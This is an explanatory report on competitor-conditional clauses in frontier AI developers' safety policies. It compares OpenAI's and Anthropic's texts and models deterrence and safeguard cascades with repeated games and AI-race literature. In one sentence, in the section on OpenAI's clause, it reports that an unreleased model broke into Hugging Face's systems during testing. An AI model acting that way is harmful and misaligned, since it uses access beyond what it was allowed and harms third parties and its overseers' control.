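# How to design competitor-conditional AI safety clauses that do not drive safeguards down

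## What the existing clauses say

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. Several publish a safety policy, a largely voluntary document in which the company names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it will have in place before building or releasing a model with those capabilities. Safeguards include filters against misuse, monitoring, access limits, and security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December.

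A competitor-conditional clause is a provision in such a policy that makes the developer's safeguards depend on what rival developers do. Typically, the developer may lower its own required safeguards (called relaxation below) if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones (the trigger). Such a clause can discourage cuts, because a rival that expects others to answer its cut may conclude that cutting gains it nothing. But it can also spread one company's cut to a second company and then a third, until safeguards have dropped across the industry. Much depends on how far the clause lets the developer lower its safeguards, who checks the facts, and when the exception ends. The published texts settle a few of these points and leave most of them open.

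OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) covers three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can give a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI then requires strong security and strong protections against misuse before release. A model reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI promises to halt further development at that point until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. Because OpenAI measures the novice's gain against the tools available in 2021, a rival's release cannot change the High threshold, but it can change the level of safeguards OpenAI requires once a model has crossed it.

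### Why a developer would tie its safeguards to its rivals'

The usual argument for competitor-conditional clauses is that safety is a collective-action problem. Every developer might prefer that all of them keep strong safeguards, but each bears the burden of its own and shares the benefit with everybody else. Anthropic gave this reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Its earlier policy had promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) notes that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on several developers. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses to build protections while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science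 officer, told Time magazine that he saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI made mandatory in August 2026 for its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% in computing overhead. A rival that does without such monitoring can use that computing power for other things, and any clause has to account for this temptation to skip safeguards.

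The simple version of the collective-action argument assumes, though, that a company that holds back changes little except its own position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives some grounds for doubting this. Amodei describes what he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He also concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. If both observations are right, a developer with strong safeguards leads some rivals to strengthen theirs, and a developer that slows down takes some pressure off the rest. It is hard to tell how large these effects are, since the evidence for the first is an interested party's account of his own recruiting. Amodei also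 still considers a halt to AI development infeasible.

A developer can also rewrite its policy whenever it likes, with or without a clause about rivals. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, writes that the company could always revise its policy. He adds that Anthropic had specifically warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He says people who thought the company had bound itself irrevocably had the wrong impression.

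Developers can already loosen their safety policies through ordinary amendments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member in charge of the policy) propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends changes and the company's leadership decides. A competitor clause is a restraint if it sets conditions that an ordinary amendment would not have to meet, and if the developer feels bound to use the clause when it wants to loosen. If the conditions are easy to meet, the clause is closer to permission, because it signals to every rival in advance that loosening is acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, sees both a benefit and a risk in Anthropic's change. It argues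 that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow in practice, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Marginal risk

A system's marginal risk is the risk it adds to the total from all other systems. Its absolute risk is the risk it would pose if it were the only system. Suppose a rival has already released, without safeguards, a model that can walk a novice through making a known pathogen. A second such model has the same absolute risk, but it may add little risk, because anyone who wants the help can already get it.

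Anthropic similarly defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" matters because a developer that treats its rivals' conduct as fixed has ruled out from the start that its own conduct might affect theirs. Two developers with equally unguarded models can also each calculate a marginal risk near zero, which is a problem for any clause that relies on a "no added risk" test.

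OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows for marginal risk in two places. Section 4.3 is the competitor-conditional clause itself and lists the conditions for using it. Section 4.2 covers whether safeguards are sufficient and applies to every covered release. Under section 4.2, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders who review safety cases, weighs the model's capability, the risks of severe harm described in the threat model, the safeguards in place, and "the baseline risk from other deployments". To judge that baseline, the group looks at rivals' models that have crossed a threshold and any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI does not attach the conditions of section 4.3 to this judgement, so weaker safeguards at rival companies could make a given set of OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without anyone announcing an adjustment. OpenAI may not read its framework that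 way, but a drafter who wants rivals' conduct to count only under stated conditions would have to prevent this.

### OpenAI's section 4.3

OpenAI's clause covers the possibility that another developer "might develop or release" a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. If it can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, subject to three conditions.

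Development alone is enough to trigger the clause, so a single rival's unreleased model could count. But the event must already have happened, so a forecast that a rival will cut corners is not enough. The adjustment also covers only the area concerned, so a rival's careless biology model does not allow OpenAI to loosen its cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI's summary of the change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), is narrower than the clause and mentions only a rival that "releases a high-risk system". The difference matters for verification because outsiders can examine a released model but usually not an unreleased one.

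The clause's effect depends heavily on the word "comparable", which OpenAI does not define. A rival may have better security but worse misuse filters, and OpenAI does not say whether it would compare safeguards one by one or as a whole. OpenAI would also measure rivals against the safeguards it has committed to, which could differ from those it has in place.

OpenAI does the confirming itself. The Safety Advisory Group would presumably assess the evidence, as it does for other safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership would decide. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without its participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The group may, but need not, ask independent experts for an opinion. By saying it will confirm "rigorously", OpenAI is therefore promising that its internal process will be rigorous,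 with no outside party required to verify it.

Once it has confirmed the trigger, OpenAI must assess that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but it does not define "meaningfully". Under a strict reading, OpenAI could relax only safeguards that a rival's release had already made pointless, though a looser reading would allow a good deal more.

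OpenAI must also publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment, but the clause does not require it to do so beforehand, to give reasons, or to identify the rival. In its 2025 summary, however, OpenAI writes that it "would first" confirm the change in the risk landscape and acknowledge the adjustment. A reader could take that as a promise of prior notice, though a sentence in a company announcement is a weak basis for one.

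The last condition, the most distinctive part of the clause, directly addresses the danger of a race to the bottom. OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to validate this claim. This stops OpenAI from becoming the least protective developer and obliges it to show evidence about its own safeguards, which is easier than showing evidence about someone else's. But the required level depends on the rival, so if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI can meet the condition with very little, and the remaining protection has to come from the condition on overall risk. The clause also refers to "the other AI developer" in the singular. With two or three careless rivals at different levels, OpenAI would have to choose which one to stay above. The clause also doesn't specify who should receive the information, such as the public, a government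 or an auditor.

The word "could" in section 4.3 affects the clause's value as a deterrent, because OpenAI reserves the option to adjust without committing to respond to a rival's cut. "Accordingly" hints that a response would be proportionate but doesn't specify its size. The possibility that OpenAI will loosen its safeguards would somewhat discourage a rival that fears a less careful OpenAI, but it could encourage one that doesn't want to be alone in loosening its own.

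Section 4.3 also lacks features one would expect in a clause meant to be temporary: an end date, a notice period, confirmation of the trigger by an outside body, and a rule for returning to the earlier level if the rival repairs its safeguards or withdraws its model. The nearest substitute is OpenAI's general promise to review the framework at least once a year.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* may also limit the clause in practice. It explains how the company meets its legal duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It sets a lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI states that it does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. The passages on accepting risk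 do not make exceptions for rivals' conduct. OpenAI describes the two frameworks as complementary, so this second test would still apply on paper after a relaxation under section 4.3.

Constantin reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The announcement came after OpenAI found that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability, and after an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. The analysis above covers version 2, and a new version could keep, tighten or drop section 4.3.

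### Anthropic's texts from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, and its treatment of rivals has changed in kind. The first version, of September 2023, allowed a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, pushing ahead so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, in a case where AI would help in the defence. An ordinary commercial rival with poor safeguards would not have met that description.

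Version 2.0, of October 2024, replaced this with a much broader footnote. The footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was on track to pass one imminently, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Anthropic promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

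The footnote required less evidence than OpenAI's clause, which came six months later. A rival merely "on track" could trigger it, and it did not require the developer to stay more protective than that rival. Unlike OpenAI's clause, however, it required the developer to work against the conditions that had made the relaxation attractive. This duty makes the clause more burdensome to use. It also partly answers the complaint that a developer that treats its rivals' risks as unavoidable has stopped trying to avoid them.

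Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separates what it plans to do whatever other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. This version was also the first to include an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The earlier footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards from a high starting point if rivals' safeguards were weak. The appendix instead starts from a lower level and raises Anthropic's safeguards if rivals' safeguards are strong or if it has no rivals. Critics and defenders disagree about whether the lower starting point was itself a relaxation of the policy.

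The appendix in version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, lists three scenarios, each with a commitment. Two of the scenarios depend on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic applies to a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation.

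In the scenario Anthropic calls "Anthropic in the lead", the company has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. Anthropic then commits to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival can end it by catching up, regardless of how good the rival's safeguards are.

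If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors that have or will soon have highly capable models can make strong safety arguments of their own, it will meet or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, again delaying if necessary. A single careless competitor is enough to remove this obligation. One careless competitor can have a similar effect under OpenAI's clause, by triggering permission to relax safeguards.

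The remaining commitment, "General upleveling", applies when a competitor has adopted a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

The list omits the case that worries people most, in which Anthropic and at least one competitor both have highly capable models and the competitor's safeguards are weak. Anthropic makes no commitment to delay in that case. It does write that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix leaves out, and according to its policy changelog (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.1 made clearer that the company is free to pause whenever it thinks fit. That freedom is valuable, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing.

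The two companies' texts also set different defaults for when the facts about a rival are uncertain. OpenAI may loosen its safeguards only after rigorous confirmation, so they stay in place when there is doubt. Anthropic's extra commitments bind only on clear or strong evidence, so the same doubt means they do not apply. Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it will not have enough information to determine which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. The difference in defaults may be the most consequential one between the two texts, because information about rivals' internal safeguards is scarce.

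Anthropic's main procedural checks are in the rules for its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, rather than in the appendix. If it concludes that the industry-wide risk from systems such as its own is high, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds of marginal risk, it must describe how its capabilities and protections compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to press for regulation. The last requirement partly preserves the 2024 promise. When marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Normally, approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer is enough. Outside review is compulsory when a report covers highly capable models and has redactions so significant that readers could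 not judge its conclusions.

These provisions moved closer to use in November 2026. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a 10 November filing that it had met its automated-research threshold, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, the company had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. It is therefore an open question whether Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model in the appendix's sense.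 If so, the commitment that applies depends on what its competitors have. In a 5 November statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

### Other developers, and the record of use

Google DeepMind and Meta made room for rivals in less explicit ways. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. This competitor-conditional clause leaves out nearly every detail, including a trigger, a confirmation step and a limit on the response. In its Frontier AI Framework, also of February 2025, Meta accounted for rivals in the risk thresholds, which depended on whether a model would "uniquely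 enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model can hardly do that if a competitor's product already enables the same scenario. The developer then has no relaxation to announce, because the safeguard requirement never applied.

No developer appears to have announced that it relaxed safeguards under one of these clauses. OpenAI's rules allow this only if the company publicly acknowledges it, and the changes it announced in August 2026 instead increased monitoring and paused some training. Anthropic's July 2026 policy still said that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, "has not yet arisen".

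In the clearest case of a developer citing rivals as a reason to promise less, Anthropic amended its policy in February 2026 instead of invoking the 2024 footnote. This is only one episode, and Anthropic's defenders would describe it as candour about a promise that no company could keep alone. Still, it suggests that a developer under competitive pressure may bypass a clause with demanding conditions, so a designer has to consider the amendment procedure as well as the clause.

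### The design choices compared

The table shows what OpenAI's version 2 and Anthropic's version 3.4 provide on each point a drafter must settle. "Open" means the company has left the point undecided.

| Design choice | OpenAI, section 4.3 (April 2025) | Anthropic, Appendix A and Risk Report rules (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | May lower safeguards when a rival is careless | Promises more when it leads or when all relevant rivals are careful |
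| Trigger | A rival's High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Evidence about rivals' capabilities and the strength of their safety measures |
| Size of the response | "Accordingly"; otherwise open | Match or exceed careful rivals; open when a rival is careless |
| Fixed minimum | None in absolute terms; must stay above the rival and not meaningfully raise overall risk | The company's own plans, which do not depend on rivals but which it can amend |
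| Forgiveness of a single lapse | Open | Open |
| Duration | Open | Open, though each Risk Report has to justify going ahead afresh |
| Notice | Public acknowledgement, with no set time | Disclosure in Risk Reports, with no advance notice |
| Confirmation | By OpenAI itself, "rigorously" | By Anthropic itself; outside review of some Risk Reports |
| Number of rivals | One is enough to permit a relaxation | One careless rival is enough to lift the duty to match careful ones |
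| Way back up | Open | Duty to match once all relevant rivals are careful; effort to copy better protections |

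## Deterrence and the downward ratchet in a simple repeated game

Most of the points that the two companies leave open concern how strongly a developer should respond to a careless rival, and for how long. Game theorists study such questions with repeated games, in which the same players choose repeatedly and can base each choice on what the others did before. The model below has only two developers and two numbers, so a reader can check every result by hand. The worked examples in later sections use the same numbers.

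### The payoffs

Developers A and B each choose a safeguard level every round, from 0 (no safeguards) to 1 (full safeguards). A round is roughly one release cycle. A developer's shortfall is its distance below full safeguards on a scale of 100 points, so a level of 0.8 is a shortfall of 20 points. In each round a developer earns *b* times its rival's level minus *c* times its own, with b = 3 and c = 1:

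A's payoff = 3 × (B's level) − 1 × (A's level)

| A's payoff in one round | B keeps full safeguards | B keeps none |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps full safeguards | 2 | −1 |
| A keeps none | 3 | 0 |

The values of b and c are illustrative, and nobody has measured either for a real developer. Most of the results depend on their ratio.

A developer gains from its rival's safeguards in two ways. They lower a risk that both share, since a catastrophe caused by B's model could harm A's staff and customers along with everyone else, and even a much smaller one would probably lead regulators to crack down on the whole industry. They also slow the rival, for instance by taking up computing power. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly separates the hazard that racing firms impose on each other from the contest between them. The distinction matters below because relaxing a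 safeguard can hurt a rival in one of these ways and not the other.

A's safeguards also protect A, so c is their cost minus the value of that protection. If the protection were worth more to A than the cost, c would be negative, A would keep its safeguards whatever B did, and nobody would need a clause. With c = 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each developer gains 1 by dropping its safeguards whatever the other does, but each gets 0 if both drop them and 2 if both keep them.

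### When a threat deters

In a single round, nothing stops either developer from cutting safeguards. In a repeated game, A can announce that it will keep full safeguards as long as B does and drop them permanently after any cut by B. This strategy is called a grim trigger. Whether it deters B depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much B values the next round relative to this one.

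If B keeps full safeguards, it earns 2 in every round, which is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ). If B cuts completely, it earns 3 now and 0 in every later round, because its best reply to a rival with no safeguards is to have none either. A partial cut saves less and brings the same response, so if a complete cut doesn't pay, no cut does. The threat therefore deters B if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, that is, if δ ≥ 1/3. For any b and c, the same steps give δ ≥ c/b.

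No other threat can sustain full safeguards at a lower δ than the grim trigger. A developer that drops its own safeguards earns at least 0 whatever its rival does, and the grim trigger already pushes it down to 0. The threat is also credible, since A has no reason to keep safeguards once it expects B to have none.

If b is smaller than c, reciprocity fails however patient the developers are. Take b = 1 and c = 3. Two developers with full safeguards earn −2 each and two with none earn 0 each, so the punishment would leave B better off. No other arrangement can sustain safeguards either. Each unit of safeguards takes c from one developer and gives b to the other, so their combined earnings are below 0 if either keeps any safeguards. At least one of them must then be earning less than 0, and it can do better by dropping its safeguards for good.

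The condition δ ≥ 1/3 looks easy to meet. A company that discounts money at 10% a year and releases a model every six months would have a δ of about 0.95 from discounting alone, but δ must also include the chance of another round. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), a race that continues after each round with probability ω lasts 1/(1 − ω) rounds on average. If δ is read as ω, a δ of 1/3 corresponds to a race that lasts only 1.5 rounds on average. If the company thought each round had an even chance of being the last, its δ would fall to about 0.48, which is still enough. The threshold is this low partly because permanent relaxation is the harshest response available, and partly because the model leaves out factors that would raise it.

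### Cascades and ratchets

The grim trigger deters well but handles accidents badly. Two things can go wrong after a cut in safeguards, and they need separate definitions.

A cascade is a chain of at least three cuts to safeguards in which each cut after the first is a response to the one before. A ratchet is a pattern in which a developer's shortfall grows when its rival's grows but doesn't shrink when its rival's shrinks.

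Suppose each developer copies half of the other's shortfall from the previous round (a matching rate of one half). In round 1, A falls short by 20 points through an error and repairs it at once. B relaxes by 10 points in round 2, A by 5 in round 3, B by 2.5 in round 4, and so on. The cascade dies out and safeguards return almost to full, with the shortfalls over all rounds adding up to 40 points.

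If the developers use the same rule but never restore safeguards they have relaxed, B relaxes by 10 points in round 2 and A relaxes by 5 in round 3. The relaxations stop there, because half of A's 5 points is less than the 10 B has already relaxed. The chain is shorter than before, but A now earns 1.75 a round and B 1.95 indefinitely, down from 2 each. If A had no clause and ignored B's relaxation, there would be no cascade, but B would still stay 10 points below full safeguards permanently.

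The grim trigger is the rule that deters at the lowest δ, but under it the same 20-point error causes a cascade and a ratchet, leaving both developers with no safeguards from round 3 onwards.

### Whether relaxing safeguards punishes anyone

So far the model has assumed that a rival's relaxation of safeguards is a punishment. It assumes that the relaxation hurts the developer, that the developer can foresee it, and that the rival would follow through, so a developer that cuts its own safeguards loses more than it gains. Several of these assumptions are doubtful when the threatened act is making a dangerous technology less safe.

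Deterrence works only if the rival loses when the other developer relaxes its safeguards. In the model B loses 3 when A drops its safeguards, but a real B might think the danger exaggerated and care little about shared risk. The clauses also weaken deterrence, since OpenAI's condition on overall risk and Anthropic's 2024 footnote both provide for relaxations that add little danger. Such a relaxation leaves B about as safe as before, so it can hurt B only by letting A work faster or at lower cost. A clause can therefore deter without adding risk only if the commercial effect on the rival is large. If the relaxed safeguard cost A little and didn't slow it much, b may be well below 3 and perhaps below c.

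The harm also falls mostly on people whose losses don't appear in the payoffs. Suppose a complete cut by one developer does *h* of harm to the public each round. Permanent relaxation on both sides then does 2*h* of harm each round, but *h* doesn't appear in the condition δ ≥ c/b. A threat can meet that condition and still be a bad one to make if there is a fair chance that a developer will have to carry it out. Economists often apply repeated games to cartels, where the punishment for breaking ranks is a price war that benefits customers, whereas the punishment here would harm the public.

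Threats often fail because carrying them out hurts whoever made them, but A gains 1 in the round in which it relaxes its safeguards. This makes A's threat easier to believe, but it also means that A may use a lapse by B as an excuse for a cut it already wanted. In the model, A is restrained by the prospect that B will treat such a cut as unprovoked and respond in kind, in which case A gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. A clause can weaken this restraint because it is meant to make some cuts legitimate. If B and the public accept that A's cut was justified, A faces no penalty for it.

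Both dangers depend on c. A developer that finds safeguards burdensome will readily carry out the threat, but it will also look for pretexts. A developer whose leaders care about the public, or whose customers insist on safeguards, has no use for a pretext, but its rivals have little reason to believe its threat. No developer has announced a relaxation, but this doesn't settle which danger is greater, because amending the policy is easier than invoking the clause.

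The threat of relaxing safeguards may still deter competitors, but these points suggest that it works best between developers that compete closely and fear the same disaster, and that the number 3 in the model overstates its strength.

### What models of AI races find

Most formal models of AI races explain why developers cut safeguards, and fewer cover how threats could deter them from doing so. In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the team's safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e, the enmity,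 measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. With μ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between the two teams reduces their chance of disaster to zero. The paper's surprising result is that the chance rises from 50% to about 67% if two teams with full enmity each learn their own capability. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a follow-up paper, finds that when teams learn their rivals' capabilities, those that are far apart compete less and those that are close cut more corners.

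Armstrong and his co-authors have each team choose its safety level once, so no team can respond to another's cut and threats have no role. They suggest that in a longer race each team would trim its precautions a little in response to the others until none wanted to cut further. They call this a "ratchet effect (or race to the bottom)", which in the terms used here is a cascade that settles at a low level. They don't examine whether the teams would ever raise their precautions again.

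In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects reaching the goal to leave it worse off. They find that commitment devices can help in some settings but not all.

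*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between teams as a repeated game. Safe teams pay a cost in every round and move at normal speed. Unsafe teams avoid that cost and move faster, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Teams earn some income each round, and the first to finish takes a large prize. Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others play tit-for-tat, starting safe and then copying their rival's last move. More successful strategies spread by imitation.

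In a short race, where the prize is much larger than the income from each round, adding the copying teams makes no difference. The unsafe team gets ahead in the first round and takes the whole prize because the copier reacts one round late. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the teams would be better off all being safe when the risk of a setback exceeds about 33%, but safe conduct prevails only above about 78%. In a long race, where income along the way matters more than the prize, the safe and copying teams do better than the unsafe ones, and the copiers confine unsafe conduct to cases where the risk is low. In these results, reciprocity therefore helps only when the game lasts long enough for a response to matter.

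In the same research programme, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that outside sanctions on all unsafe conduct also suppress useful innovation where the risk is low, while sanctions that apply only where there is a voluntary commitment to safety avoid this. A rival's conduct usually triggers a competitor-conditional clause whether or not the rival has promised anything. A narrower clause might apply only when rivals break their own published commitments, though this would give them a reason not to make any.

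*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is the closest match to the question of deterrence. It models two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the risk can grow with the gap between them. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down briefly even if its rival never did. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are stable, and a firm loses by slowing down alone. In one example, it earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start.

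Fudenberg and Koh prove that the firms can keep pace with safety research forever if and only if each does at least as well that way as when both race, provided the hazard never gets so high that racing would be irrational. A grim trigger deters them from racing. This payoff comparison plays the same role as δ ≥ c/b. The limit on the hazard matters because a firm that feared the disaster enough would not race merely to punish its rival.

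Two details of Fudenberg and Koh's model matter for using relaxation as a threat. First, the risk of disaster depends only on the leading firm, so a firm that is behind can reduce the leader's profits but cannot add to the risk until it overtakes. Second, the firms care about disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society.

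*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) also provides some experimental evidence about how people respond to an unsafe rival. The experiment paired online participants, each playing a company that chose between safe and unsafe development each round. Unsafe development moved a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised that company's own risk of losing everything at the end. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

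The 338 participants in the analysis were more likely to choose unsafe work after their opponent had done so. For a participant who had played safe and was level in the race, the odds were about 1.8 times as high. Participants also chose unsafe work more often when they fell behind. These patterns come from exploratory analyses done after both of the study's pre-registered hypotheses failed, and the researchers warn against reading them as causal.

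The experiment's results are better evidence for cascades than for deterrence. In each round, a rival's switch to safe work raises a participant's payoff by 0.4 (b), while the participant's own switch lowers it by 1.4 (c). Participants copied unsafe moves even though b is below c, which means mutual safety was not worth defending, leaving aside the final prize and the risk of a setback.

### Where the model is too simple

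The Prisoner's Dilemma may be the wrong model of an AI race. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that a race to build superintelligence becomes a Stag Hunt once the chance of disaster is high enough. In a Stag Hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other shows restraint, and prefers to race only if the other races. The threshold falls as disaster gets worse relative to winning, from 50% when disaster is as bad as winning is good to 10% when it is 9 times as bad.

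Some developers talk as if they were in that position. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Amodei agreed that this would be better. The model above cannot represent such a game, because in it a developer saves 1 by cutting safeguards whether or not its rival cuts. In a Stag Hunt nobody needs deterring, and the main danger is that one developer wrongly believes another has cut. A clause that permits relaxation on weak evidence would increase that danger.

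The game may also have a known last round. If both developers knew that round 10 was the last, neither would have a reason to keep its safeguards in that round. The threat of dropping safeguards in round 10 would then deter nothing in round 9, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain end avoids this, which is why the experiment above used one. But a high δ today is not enough if both developers can foresee a date after which neither would keep its safeguards, because the same reasoning would apply backward from that date.

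Deterrence is harder still if the race could end with one winner taking all. Suppose that a developer which cuts first gains a lead worth an extra V, which its rival's response can't take away. The threat then deters only if 2/(1 − δ) is at least 3 + V, so δ must be at least (1 + V)/(3 + V). This threshold is 1/3 when V = 0, as before. It rises to 1/2 when V = 1, and to 0.8 when V = 7, the value of three and a half rounds of mutual safeguards. The company with an even chance of another round would be deterred only in the first case. How large V is for real developers is unclear. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that most existing models assume a winner-take-all race or an arms race and that AI development need not follow either pattern.

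Finally, the model lets developers undo a cut in the next round. That is realistic for monitoring or access limits, but nobody can recall model weights once they are public. A's threat is as strong as ever before B publishes a dangerous model, but afterwards B has nothing to restore and A has nothing to gain by offering to forgive. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's later model, capabilities that already exceed what safety research can handle keep creating risk during a pause. A's response can be irreversible too. If A relaxed its safeguards by publishing its own weights, that would be a ratchet even if the clause ended the relaxation after one round.

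## Matching a rival's actual safeguards or relaxing wholesale

Under the grim trigger, a company drops its safeguards entirely after any cut by a rival, however small. A real clause could allow a more moderate response. OpenAI's version provides only that the company could adjust "accordingly", so a drafter still has to decide what should happen when a rival falls 20 points short of full safeguards rather than 100.

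Under wholesale relaxation, a developer drops its own requirement for as long as its rival falls short by any amount. Under exact matching, the developer copies the rival's full shortfall in the next round. Under partial matching, it copies only a fraction. The share it copies is the matching rate, m, which is 1 for exact matching and less than 1 for partial matching.

### Wholesale relaxation

Wholesale relaxation is the easiest response to draft, because the company only has to establish that its rival has fallen short, not by how much. It is also very harsh. Suppose δ is 0.9 and B cuts its safeguards by 20 points for one round, which saves it 0.2. If A drops everything in the next round, B loses 3, worth 2.7 today, which is more than 13 times what it saved.

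Because wholesale relaxation is the same size for every cut, it gives B no reason to keep a cut small. Once B has cut 20 points, cutting the other 80 saves it another 0.8 and brings no further penalty. Economists who study crime call this a loss of marginal deterrence. If the penalty for a small theft equals the penalty for a large one, the thief may as well take more. Wholesale relaxation also deters a complete cut no better than exact matching does. In both cases B saves 1 and then loses 3δ, so deterring the cut requires δ to be at least 1/3.

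Accidents are the greater worry. If both developers have a wholesale clause and A slips by 20 points for one round, B has no safeguards in round 2, A has none in round 3, and they keep alternating. A 1-point slip has the same effect. A drafter could require a larger shortfall before the clause applies, but then cuts just under that size would not trigger it.

### The window for partial matching

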